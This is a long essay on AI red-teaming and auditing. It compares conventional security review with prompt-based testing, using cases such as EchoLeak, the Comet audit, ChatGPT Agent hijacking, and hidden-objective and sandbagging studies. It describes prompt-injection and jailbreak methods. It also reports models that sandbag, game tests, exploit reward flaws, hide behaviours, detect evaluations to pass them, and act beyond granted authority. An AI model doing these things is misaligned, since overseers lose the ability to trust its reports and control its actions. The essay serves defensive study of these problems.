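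A red-teamer in such a company must be able to deliver bad news to powerful people without losing their job. Security consultants may be better prepared for this than most, because clients hire them to find problems and they can leave when the contract ends. The testers in Ren's study often had little authority. One government project had six junior red-teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

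The anonymous testers also had to deal with a lot of disturbing material, usually without professional support. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained of its effects or left. The strain of such work is one of the few points on which the companies and the testers clearly agree. Bullwinkel et al. and Ahmad et al. both acknowledge it and recommend mental health support for testers.

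Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a more academic group of 22 people who had published or used collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. All had a background in computer science, and seven described safety or security as their area. The researchers had excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so the small number of security people doesn't show that the field as a whole lacks them.

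Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search through all possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. They cared about how often their attacks succeeded, how much of the search space they covered and how varied the attacks were. The other two, who came from natural language processing, treated it more like detecting hate speech or contradictions in a conversation. Microsoft's approach, by contrast, starts with a particular product and the people it could hurt. Nineteen studied only single messages, although some interviewees knew that a model may refuse a request at first and agree after a longer conversation.

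Several red teamers recognized that they needed help. One pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Another wasn't sure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law where he worked differed from the law at home. A third had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic warning that he would go blind, while the Chinese answer was not to worry and to keep using the phone. He could notice the contradiction without training in security or medicine because he could read both languages.

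But none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. One disliked rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. A PhD student needs to publish a new method, but a product team can use an old one as long as it finds the flaw before customers do.

### Different targets, different experts

| Who does the testing | What they mostly test | Expertise they describe |
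|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI red team | Products and models before release | Security, psychology, linguistics, weapons, many languages |
| OpenAI's outside testers | New models and their safeguards | Natural science, cybersecurity, medicine, law, regional politics |
| Scale's cyber testers | Whether models help hackers | Cybersecurity |
| People whom Ren and colleagues interviewed | Mostly chatbots and apps, often against set rules | Varies from hacking to knowledge of banned topics |
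| People whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed | Language models, using collections of prompts | Computer science, mainly language processing and machine learning |

Most of the differences come from what each group tests. Microsoft sells assistants that can open mailboxes and files, so its team has conventional software to attack as well as a model. OpenAI often wants to know what a new model can do, sometimes before the model has safeguards, and a chemist can help with that more than a penetration tester can. A company that mainly worries about breaking a government's speech rules wants people who know those rules.

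Microsoft and OpenAI both say that security skill isn't enough and that they need people who can recognise harm in a particular subject, language or culture. Some of the academic testers agree, though they hadn't acted on this view. The companies' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently by measuring results. They may instead have read each other's work, faced the same criticism of their products, or wanted to reassure the public by saying that they employ psychologists.

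Neither company has published a comparison that would settle the matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases from more than 80 operations, chosen to illustrate their lessons, so readers can't tell how many operations found nothing or how often a specialist made the difference. The interview studies recorded what people said about their work but didn't measure how well they did it. To test how much specialists help, a company could give the same product and equal time to two teams, one of security engineers and the other with half of them replaced by specialists. A panel that didn't know which team had found what would then count the different flaws and rate their severity.

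The accounts are still some evidence of which skills are useful. Microsoft has kept adding specialists for several years despite the cost of their salaries, so its managers presumably think the specialists find flaws that others miss. But the managers could be wrong, and they can't easily notice flaws that nobody on the team found.

AI agents may be about to change the mix of skills again. Microsoft's AI red team and conventional red team are still separate organisations, but they work together more and more because of agents. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO that agents combine all the risks of ordinary software with all the risks of AI, and he expects the "AI" in "AI red teaming" to become almost redundant one day. Microsoft had reason to hire a psychologist when chatbots could only talk, but agents that can issue refunds and search a customer database are a reason to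 bring back people who know how to break into databases.

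## Where does ordinary security expertise find what prompting misses?

A product built on a language model also contains ordinary software, such as a login system, a database and programs that handle uploaded files. Any of these can be insecure in ways that auditors have known about for decades, and a tester who only talks to the model may never notice.

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, separates risks that agents share with other software from those that arise when a model's output controls software. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need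 adapting. That claim is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify which principles need adapting, or how much.

### Flaws that have nothing to do with the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI red team examined a service that used generative AI to process videos. The service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for reading and converting video, which made it vulnerable to server-side request forgery. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach. An attacker who uploaded a specially made video file might have reached resources inside the company's network and gained further privileges.

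The testers began by scanning the services the application used, as they might in any penetration test. Someone who only prompted the model would very likely have missed this flaw, because it was in how the server read the file. The developers made the fixes an auditor would have recommended for a website with no AI in it. They installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, so another flaw in it should do less damage.

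Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe research by Weiss and colleagues on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct the models' encrypted answers from the lengths of the tokens, the small pieces of text that make up an answer. The flaw was in how the companies transmitted the answers, so changing the models' training would not have fixed it.

In 2024 Microsoft's red team gave a talk called *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* at BlueHat India, a security conference. According to its summary, prompt injection got all the attention while traditional security failures were "still top billing". One example was credentials left in Copilot's source code. Someone with the code can find these with a simple search, but someone prompting Copilot has no particular reason to look for them.

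More recent evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents released in January 2026. People filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) places only 11 of them, or 2.3%, in the agent's context window, the text given to the model. The flaws tended to involve components that trusted each other too readily, or checks that depended on the exact form of a piece of text. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) used Reddit discussions and GitHub security reports, and identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types. Most involved access control failures, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution, which an experienced auditor would recognise.

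These counts probably exaggerate how much of the danger lies in ordinary software. People tend to file advisories about flaws a developer can fix, and security researchers are good at finding the kinds of flaws they already know. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions might appear in a list of advisories once, if at all, even though attackers can exploit it repeatedly.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of tests of agents already in use. The red team found that prompt injection through outside content was still the most reliable way into a system. So ordinary flaws may be more numerous even if many attacks on agents begin with the model.

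### When software trusts the model too much

Microsoft (2026) described two flaws that its researchers found in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. To demonstrate one, they built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city's name to a search function, which inserted the name into a line of code and ran that line. Anyone who could influence what the model passed might therefore be able to run commands on the computer. The developers had foreseen this and added a list of forbidden terms, but the researchers found a way around it.

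An auditor could have spotted this without testing the model. Running text as code is notoriously dangerous, and lists of forbidden terms often fail because an attacker can write the same thing another way. A person chatting with the hotel finder might have noticed that strange city names produced strange results, but would have had little reason to suspect the cause.

The other flaw involved a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without endangering the computer that hosts it. Semantic Kernel had a function for copying files from the sandbox to that computer, and a developer had accidentally labelled it as a tool the model could use. An attacker who controlled the model could therefore copy a malicious file out of the sandbox. Microsoft removed the label, which was enough to stop the attack, and added a check on where the function could save files.

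Microsoft concludes that the model wasn't at fault, because it did its job of turning language into requests for tools. This slightly understates the model's role, since an attacker also needed a prompt injection to steer it. But Microsoft fixed both flaws without retraining the model. It advises developers to treat any value the model can influence as if an attacker had written it, which is how careful programmers already treat whatever a user types into a website.

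In a July 2026 case, the software failed to check who was giving the model instructions. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant never checked whether a click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, the firm that found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. An attacker wouldn't have needed any skill at persuading the model, because the tasks were already built in.

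### Is prompt injection an old problem?

Sending data separately from commands protects a database from SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent defence against indirect prompt injection. In both attacks, a system treats an outsider's data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, reports that many people with web security experience compare the two, which he thinks is dangerous. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

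An auditor can confirm a fix to the database code by reading it, but has to test a fix to the model repeatedly to see whether it worked. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect layers of defence and safer design to make prompt injection much less of a problem without eliminating it, as has happened with buffer overflows since the early 2000s. David C would presumably reply that some processors can now label memory by its purpose and enforce the separation, but nobody knows how to do this inside a language model. In practice the two sides give similar advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers must assume that a model receiving untrusted input can produce any output, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage.

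David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, another old problem, in which a user tricks a program that has more authority than they do into misusing that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let R be the set of pairs (x, resource) where x is a person or program allowed to use the resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy if it opens a resource for a user when (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) isn't. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, looks it up.

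An auditor can fix the salary case by making the agent use the employee's permissions instead of its own. The same fix doesn't protect the email assistant. Its user is allowed to read every message in the inbox, so (user, inbox) is in R and the check passes. The person without permission is the stranger who sent the malicious email, and the system might not treat the sender as someone making a request.

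*Silent Egress* (2026) explains the difference in terms of intention. In a traditional case, the program misidentifies whom it is serving. An agent may correctly identify the user but fail to determine whether the user wanted it to follow the instructions on a web page. The paper also compares agent hijacking to server-side request forgery, as in Microsoft's video case, where an attacker had to make a file that would exploit one particular component. An attacker who hijacks an agent can describe the desired result in ordinary language and let the model select the tools.

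David C therefore recommends limiting what the model can do instead of relying on it to recognise an attack. He likes a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing information from someone drops to that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would be much safer but less useful, because the assistant couldn't check the user's calendar to answer a new client who wants a meeting.

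### Checking what the model asks for

A less drastic approach is to check every action before it happens. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three control which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks whether a particular action is allowed, such as a refund of a specific amount to a specific account. He doesn't call this a vulnerability in the toolkits, because developers can add the check and are responsible for doing so.

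He could establish all this by reading the code, but not how often a model would request an unauthorised refund. For that he used a separate trial of 27 models, in which malicious instructions were hidden in the material the models had to work with and made to look like a necessary part of the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action 60% of the time and the 15 leading models 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The trial counted attempts in a test environment, so these figures aren't the rate at which real companies lose money.

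Mellafe Zuvic then built his own check, which compares each request with rules the model can't change. Another model tried for 40 rounds to get past it, adapting after each refusal, and the check blocked all 29 of its unauthorised requests. If a language model had blocked 29 independent attempts, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. But this check is short, ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request, so an auditor can learn more by reading it than by running more attacks.

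The code that checks payments is worth reading carefully. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that programs use for the results of impossible calculations. The payment passed because this value never counts as greater than the limit. Mellafe Zuvic found the mistake with a set of 48 hand-designed tests. It is a classic programming error that security testers routinely check for.

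### Reviewing the email assistant

Suppose the email assistant can summarise new messages, search old ones and send replies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which uses almost the same example, states that an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrustworthy input, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with outsiders. The email assistant has all three, so a spam message could get it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker.

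A reviewer can find this weakness from a list of the assistant's permissions, without sending it a prompt. They can also see which changes would prevent the attack. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, but then it couldn't summarise most people's inboxes. It could work without private data, but then it would be useless as an email assistant. The remaining option is to limit what it sends, either by allowing only trusted recipients or by asking the user to approve each message before it goes out.

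But human approval can be bypassed, and in Microsoft's year of testing agents, this was the most consistently exploited failure. People got tired of approving things, or a series of individually harmless steps added up to something they would have refused. A reviewer can check that an approval screen exists and where its wording comes from. Microsoft recommends basing the wording on the action the software is about to take, not on the agent's description of it, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. Finding out whether people read the screen requires testing it on people.

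The reviewer also has to look for less obvious ways for data to leave the system. In *EchoLeak*, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant leaked private data without sending an email. It put the data in the web address of an image in its answer, and the victim's software sent the data out when it automatically loaded the image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares this with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers might have seen nothing. Receiving an email, reading the inbox and opening a web page each look legitimate, so the reviewer has to follow the data through all of them to see the danger.

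The table sets out which of the assistant's possible weaknesses a review of permissions and data flows would catch.

| Possible weakness | What a review can establish | What still needs trials |
|---|---|---|
| It opens a shared mailbox that its user may not see | Whose permissions it uses, and where they are too broad | Very little |
| It ignores the "confidential" label in some folders | Which functions skip the check | A quick test to confirm the fix |
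| Its summaries load images from outside sites | The route by which data could leave | How often the model can be tricked into using it |
| It obeys instructions in a stranger's email | That the stranger's text reaches the model, and what the model could then do | How often it obeys, with which wordings and in which languages |
| Its approval screen misleads the user | Whether the model writes the description | Whether people notice |
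| It leaves an important objection out of a summary | Almost nothing | How often this happens, with someone to judge what was important |

The review is most useful for working out the worst that could happen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends asking what an agent can reach, how much harm is still possible when the controls work, and what is the most serious action it can complete before someone else has to make a decision. If the email assistant can only prepare a draft, a hijacked model can waste the user's time but can't send the draft by itself. The reviewer still has to check that it can't leak private data some other way.

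Permission checks can't catch every unauthorized action. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices its document-signing software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The renewal may pass every technical check because the supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but nobody gave the agent authority to sign a new contract. A reviewer can flag this only by knowing what job the company meant to give the agent, as with the accountant's access to old invoices.

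### Finding the route and then testing it

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm combined both kinds of work in April 2025. Perplexity had hired it to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before launch. The auditors divided the product into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and looked at how the assistant's tools moved data between them. The assistant could open web pages, control the browser and search its history, so a malicious page might be able to use it to reach accounts the user was logged into.

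The auditors knew from the map where to attack, but they had to experiment to find out what would work. They developed four techniques, such as disguising instructions as a security check or as a message from the user. They used these to get the assistant to send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page.

One of the attacks contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Nobody could have predicted this from a diagram of the browser, even with 20 years of experience auditing code. The attack is also a poor guide to how safe the assistant was, since a model that resists one version may follow another that differs by a few letters.

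Trail of Bits chose which audit to write about and sells this kind of work, so its account isn't neutral evidence that the method works better than simply attacking the assistant. An imaginative person without security training might well have thought of hiding instructions in a web page. The map probably helped more by showing that the user's logged-in accounts were within reach, so stealing email was a realistic goal.

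### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses its own computer to browse the web and do tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI's team included experts in conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. Early access helped them understand how the product's parts fitted together, and they later attacked the released version.

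The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software. In certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could use during that session, and then impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. But CAISI at first thought that further protections in OpenAI's product made both vulnerabilities useless to an attacker.

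The team later found that it could get around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, which uses planted instructions to take over what an agent does. The full attack also got past several AI-based defences and worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

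A 50% success rate would be low for many conventional exploits, which tend to work reliably once the attacker gets the details right. The unreliability here probably came from the model, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this, nor has it said how many attempts the figure is based on. The rate is still high enough for an attacker, since about five of every ten users who encountered the attack would lose control of their sessions.

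NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI brought together specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity. OpenAI credits this mix of expertise for the result, and the order of events supports that explanation. Conventional penetration testers working alone might have found both vulnerabilities, concluded that nobody could exploit them, and listed them near the bottom of their report. If the team had known only how to manipulate models, it might have hijacked the agent without learning that this also gave it a way to take over the agent's computer.

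## How much does inside knowledge help when the target is a model?

CAISI's testers learned how ChatGPT Agent's parts fitted together before they attacked it. An auditor would call that knowing the design, which for a product built on a language model covers three things. The architecture is how the product and its safeguards are arranged, such as which filters check a message and what happens when one detects a problem. The behaviour policy is the written description of what the model should and shouldn't do. The mechanism is how the weights turn a question into an answer.

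A developer can give a tester documents about the architecture and the policy, because people wrote both. A tester who wants to understand the mechanism, which nobody wrote, has to study the weights with tools that may not be good enough to justify the effort.

### What the government testers received

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how government testers from CAISI and AISI had attacked their safeguards. The main target in Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), was Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the classifiers, access to the classifiers' scores, documents on the architecture and known weaknesses of its safeguards, and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. The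 testers could attack several configurations, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them.

OpenAI gave AISI similar help in testing its safeguards against biological misuse. It provided prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and helpful-only models, from which it had removed certain guardrails. AISI could also read the reasoning written by the models that monitor conversations for safety. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

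Seeing a classifier's score can save an attacker many attempts. Suppose an attack depends on ten yes-or-no choices about wording and works only if all ten are right. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt got through has to search 1,024 combinations, which takes about 500 attempts on average. If the score improves with every right choice, an attacker who can see it can change one choice at a time and finish in at most 11 attempts. Real classifiers' scores are less regular than this, but a tester can still use them to tell which failed attempts came close.

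Switching off protections helps in a similar way. If a message has to pass three independent layers and each lets through one attempt in ten, only one attempt in 1,000 will pass all three, and the tester may not know which layer stopped the rest. With the other two layers switched off, the tester can expect to get past each one after about ten attempts. They then have to combine the methods that worked into a single attack, which may not work.

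OpenAI's internal policy guidance also helped AISI judge by the company's own rules which answers counted as failures, and focus on the requests the company most wanted to block. A tester who gets past the safeguards might receive an explanation of how a virus enters a cell, which could have come from a school textbook, and has to know whether the developer counts this as a failure. OpenAI keeps some of these distinctions out of its public Model Spec.

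### What they found

Some of the weaknesses the testers found in Anthropic's classifiers sound simple, such as missing harmful text if it came with a false claim that a person had already reviewed it. With more work, the testers developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built a program that kept refining a weak universal jailbreak until it was effective.

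AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They included configuration errors in the product that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed some of the problems by changing the product's engineering, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further.

An auditor would recognise those configuration errors at once. The invoice website checked who owned an invoice on only some routes, and OpenAI's product evidently applied moderation on only some routes too. Anyone with a diagram of the product could have looked for the gaps by tracing where text goes, much as auditors do with ordinary software. But OpenAI credits testing of the whole product for finding these gaps, so AISI may have found them by using the product rather than by studying its architecture.

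The false claim of human review probably required no inside knowledge. A con artist or one of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed might have thought of it. But the testers could see scores, so they would have learned quickly that it worked. A hobbyist might have tried it once alongside three other tricks and never learned which one worked.

### Access came with other advantages

Anthropic concludes that deeper access lets government red teams find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also states that AISI's evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Both organizations are well placed to judge this, but they also want these partnerships to continue.

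A bigger problem is that the testers had many other advantages. AISI's team combined experts in AI red-teaming and biosecurity. It worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until at least August, meeting about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the team's findings. Anthropic was in daily contact with its testers at critical times. A team this skilled, with months to work and no risk of losing its accounts, would have found something even without seeing any documents. Neither company describes an equally skilled team that attacked the same safeguards without the access.

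Knowing the architecture very likely helped the testers, but the published accounts don't show how much. According to OpenAI, AISI used its understanding of the system's design to create attacks. Anthropic describes jailbreaks that the testers had tailored to its particular defences, which is hard to do without knowing those defences. A developer could measure the benefit fairly easily by giving half of a red team the documents on the first day and the other half the same documents two weeks later, then comparing what each half had found by then.

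Testers with so much help may also find flaws that no criminal would. OpenAI admits that real attackers don't have the conditions AISI had, and would find some of the failures much harder to encounter. Towards the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many moderation flags while developing it. If developing an attack triggers 200 flags and each has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, an account has less than a 2% chance of avoiding one. The attacker could keep opening new accounts, but that takes time and leaves more traces.

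Security engineers still have a good reason to give testers advantages that real attackers may lack. They usually assume that attackers will eventually learn the design, because documents leak and employees change jobs. That assumption supports telling testers the architecture and the content rules. It is a weaker reason to show them classifier scores, which an attacker would have to obtain continuously, or to disable account bans, which no leak could do for an attacker.

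### OpenAI's four levels of access

Before these tests, Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI had compared four versions of a model that an outside tester might receive.

| Version of the model | What testing it is good for | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | An early look at what the model can do, in time to influence later training | Harder to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and can take extra engineering to provide |
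| Before release, with some safeguards | Testing refusals and the abilities that later training adds | Doesn't show how safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in both the model and the system | Testing some of the protections around the model | May lack the enforcement and monitoring that the released product has |
| After release, as users get it | Testing everything together, including enforcement and connected tools | Users already have it |

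A tester can't learn everything from one version of a model. Tests of whether the model understands virology should use a version without safeguards, since a refusal would hide what it knows. But to find out whether a criminal could get that knowledge out of the product, the tester has to test the product itself. Findings from an early version may also be out of date by the time the developer reads them.

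None of the four levels includes architecture documents, classifier scores or weights. Ahmad and colleagues thought deeper access might help researchers study a model's internals and draw out its full abilities, but considered these four levels effective for judging the risks of releasing a model. OpenAI gave AISI considerably deeper access than these levels within about six months of the paper, so the company presumably came to see more value in it, at least for trusted testers.

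### Looking for behaviour that somebody planted

The benefit of access to the weights is harder to judge, because there is usually no way to check the tester's conclusions. Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and challenging someone else to find the misbehavior.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data. That is what one would expect if access matters, but with only one team in that position, the result could just as easily reflect its members' skill. The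 same teams cannot repeat the test with different access, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues solved this by replacing the teams with an AI agent, which starts each investigation with no memory of the previous one. They trained copies of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess.

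The agent could always chat with the model, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model, or 896 per set-up.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58% without looking inside the target model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts for unusual ways of sampling text, such as starting the target's answer for it or having it write the user's side of the conversation. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have asked the target to continue raw text, it never tried.

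The white-box tools either gave the agent information from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) or changed those activations to see what happened. Whether the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average effect of the five white-box tools compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate with white-box tools |
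|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Milder | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Extra information can make an investigator less successful. One of the tools adjusted the model's activations to push it towards honesty, but the model's output then often included confessions to faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A human investigator would have the same trouble with unreliable information.

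In other cases the agent had the right clue but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results and presenting this as a complete solution. A white-box tool detected activity related to input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Reverse engineers are good at turning such clues into precise questions, so an experienced one might have done better, though nobody tested this.

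White-box tools made a large difference for a few behaviours. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 investigations by chatting with the model, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. With either of two of the best black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16.

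The most successful tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text, worked far better on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. On the document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of investigations when the training against confessing was milder and 82.6% when it was stronger. Since its overall rate was 58%, its rate on the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. Apparently, a model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour will write another when given the beginning of one. Knowing how the developer trained a model could therefore help an auditor choose a better tool, even without access to the weights, and may be the closest equivalent to having design documents for the model's mechanism.

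These results probably understate how much inside access could help a good human auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think further work on the tools would improve its results. The planted behaviours were artificial, though, and may have left clearer traces in the model than a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training. Every model in the experiment also had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was one to find.

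### When some of the suspects are innocent

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them innocent, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team could give innocent models strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, as long as this didn't lower their test scores much.

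In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts and try different prompts. It could also use probes, which are simple programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that weren't, largely because their odd behavior looked suspicious in the transcripts.

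The probes were more informative than the transcripts and correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models across many tests. But the red team's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team had trouble telling whether each signal meant sandbagging or an unusual writing style. An auditor who finds an unchecked database command in source code doesn't normally have to wonder whether the evidence is misleading.

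In the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, and the team identified the one it had missed. But some innocent models also improved, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the team got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

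The score may understate how useful the second phase was. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon may not care whether the model was hiding the ability or just needed an example, and the training worked for that purpose. It also gave the testers a kind of inside access that has no real equivalent in a code audit, because they learned about the model by changing it rather than reading it.

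Taylor and colleagues warn that their game had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round in which prompting and reading transcripts had mostly worked. They also let the red team deliberately train models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might to fool an evaluator. Such a model could be harder to catch than one that learns to sandbag by accident.

### Can interpretability replace source code?

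Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. For years its most ambitious goal was to break a model into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour together. Complete success would give auditors something like source code for the model's inner workings.

Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Auditors probably won't have a readable version of a model's weights any time soon.

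The more modest tools can still show things that prompting misses. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at detecting tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers found and subtracted the pattern of activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Testers who could only send prompts might have suspected that the perfect score was misleading, but it would have been much harder for them to show it.

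A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into ordinary English. It trains two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. AI agents that used this tool to investigate a model with a planted fault did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic also used it while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

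This is a little like a decompiler, which also makes mistakes. But reverse engineers can often spot those mistakes because they know how people write programs, and nobody has comparable experience of what a model's activations should look like. The training also directly rewards a description only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

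Even a perfect translation of a model's activations would show only what the model computed while it processed a particular piece of text. Source code shows what a program would do with any input, so an auditor can search it for every function that lacks a check. Activations are closer to a detailed log. An auditor can use them to find out why the email assistant obeyed one hidden instruction, but not which others it would obey, so they still have to think of the inputs to try.

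A good log may soon become more valuable, however. Lindsey's team worries that models do more and more of their thinking without writing it down. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AISI found the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models useful in 2025, but if monitor models change in the same way, testers will learn less from reading it.

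Security people would have to learn most of this from scratch. Their habit of forming a guess and designing a test for it should help, and someone used to an imperfect decompiler may be appropriately suspicious of an English description of activations. But training a probe, or working out why one gives false alarms, requires a background in machine learning. The 2025 and 2026 experiments give little reason to think that an ordinary auditor would learn much from the weights without a colleague who has that background.

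### Evaluators inside the company

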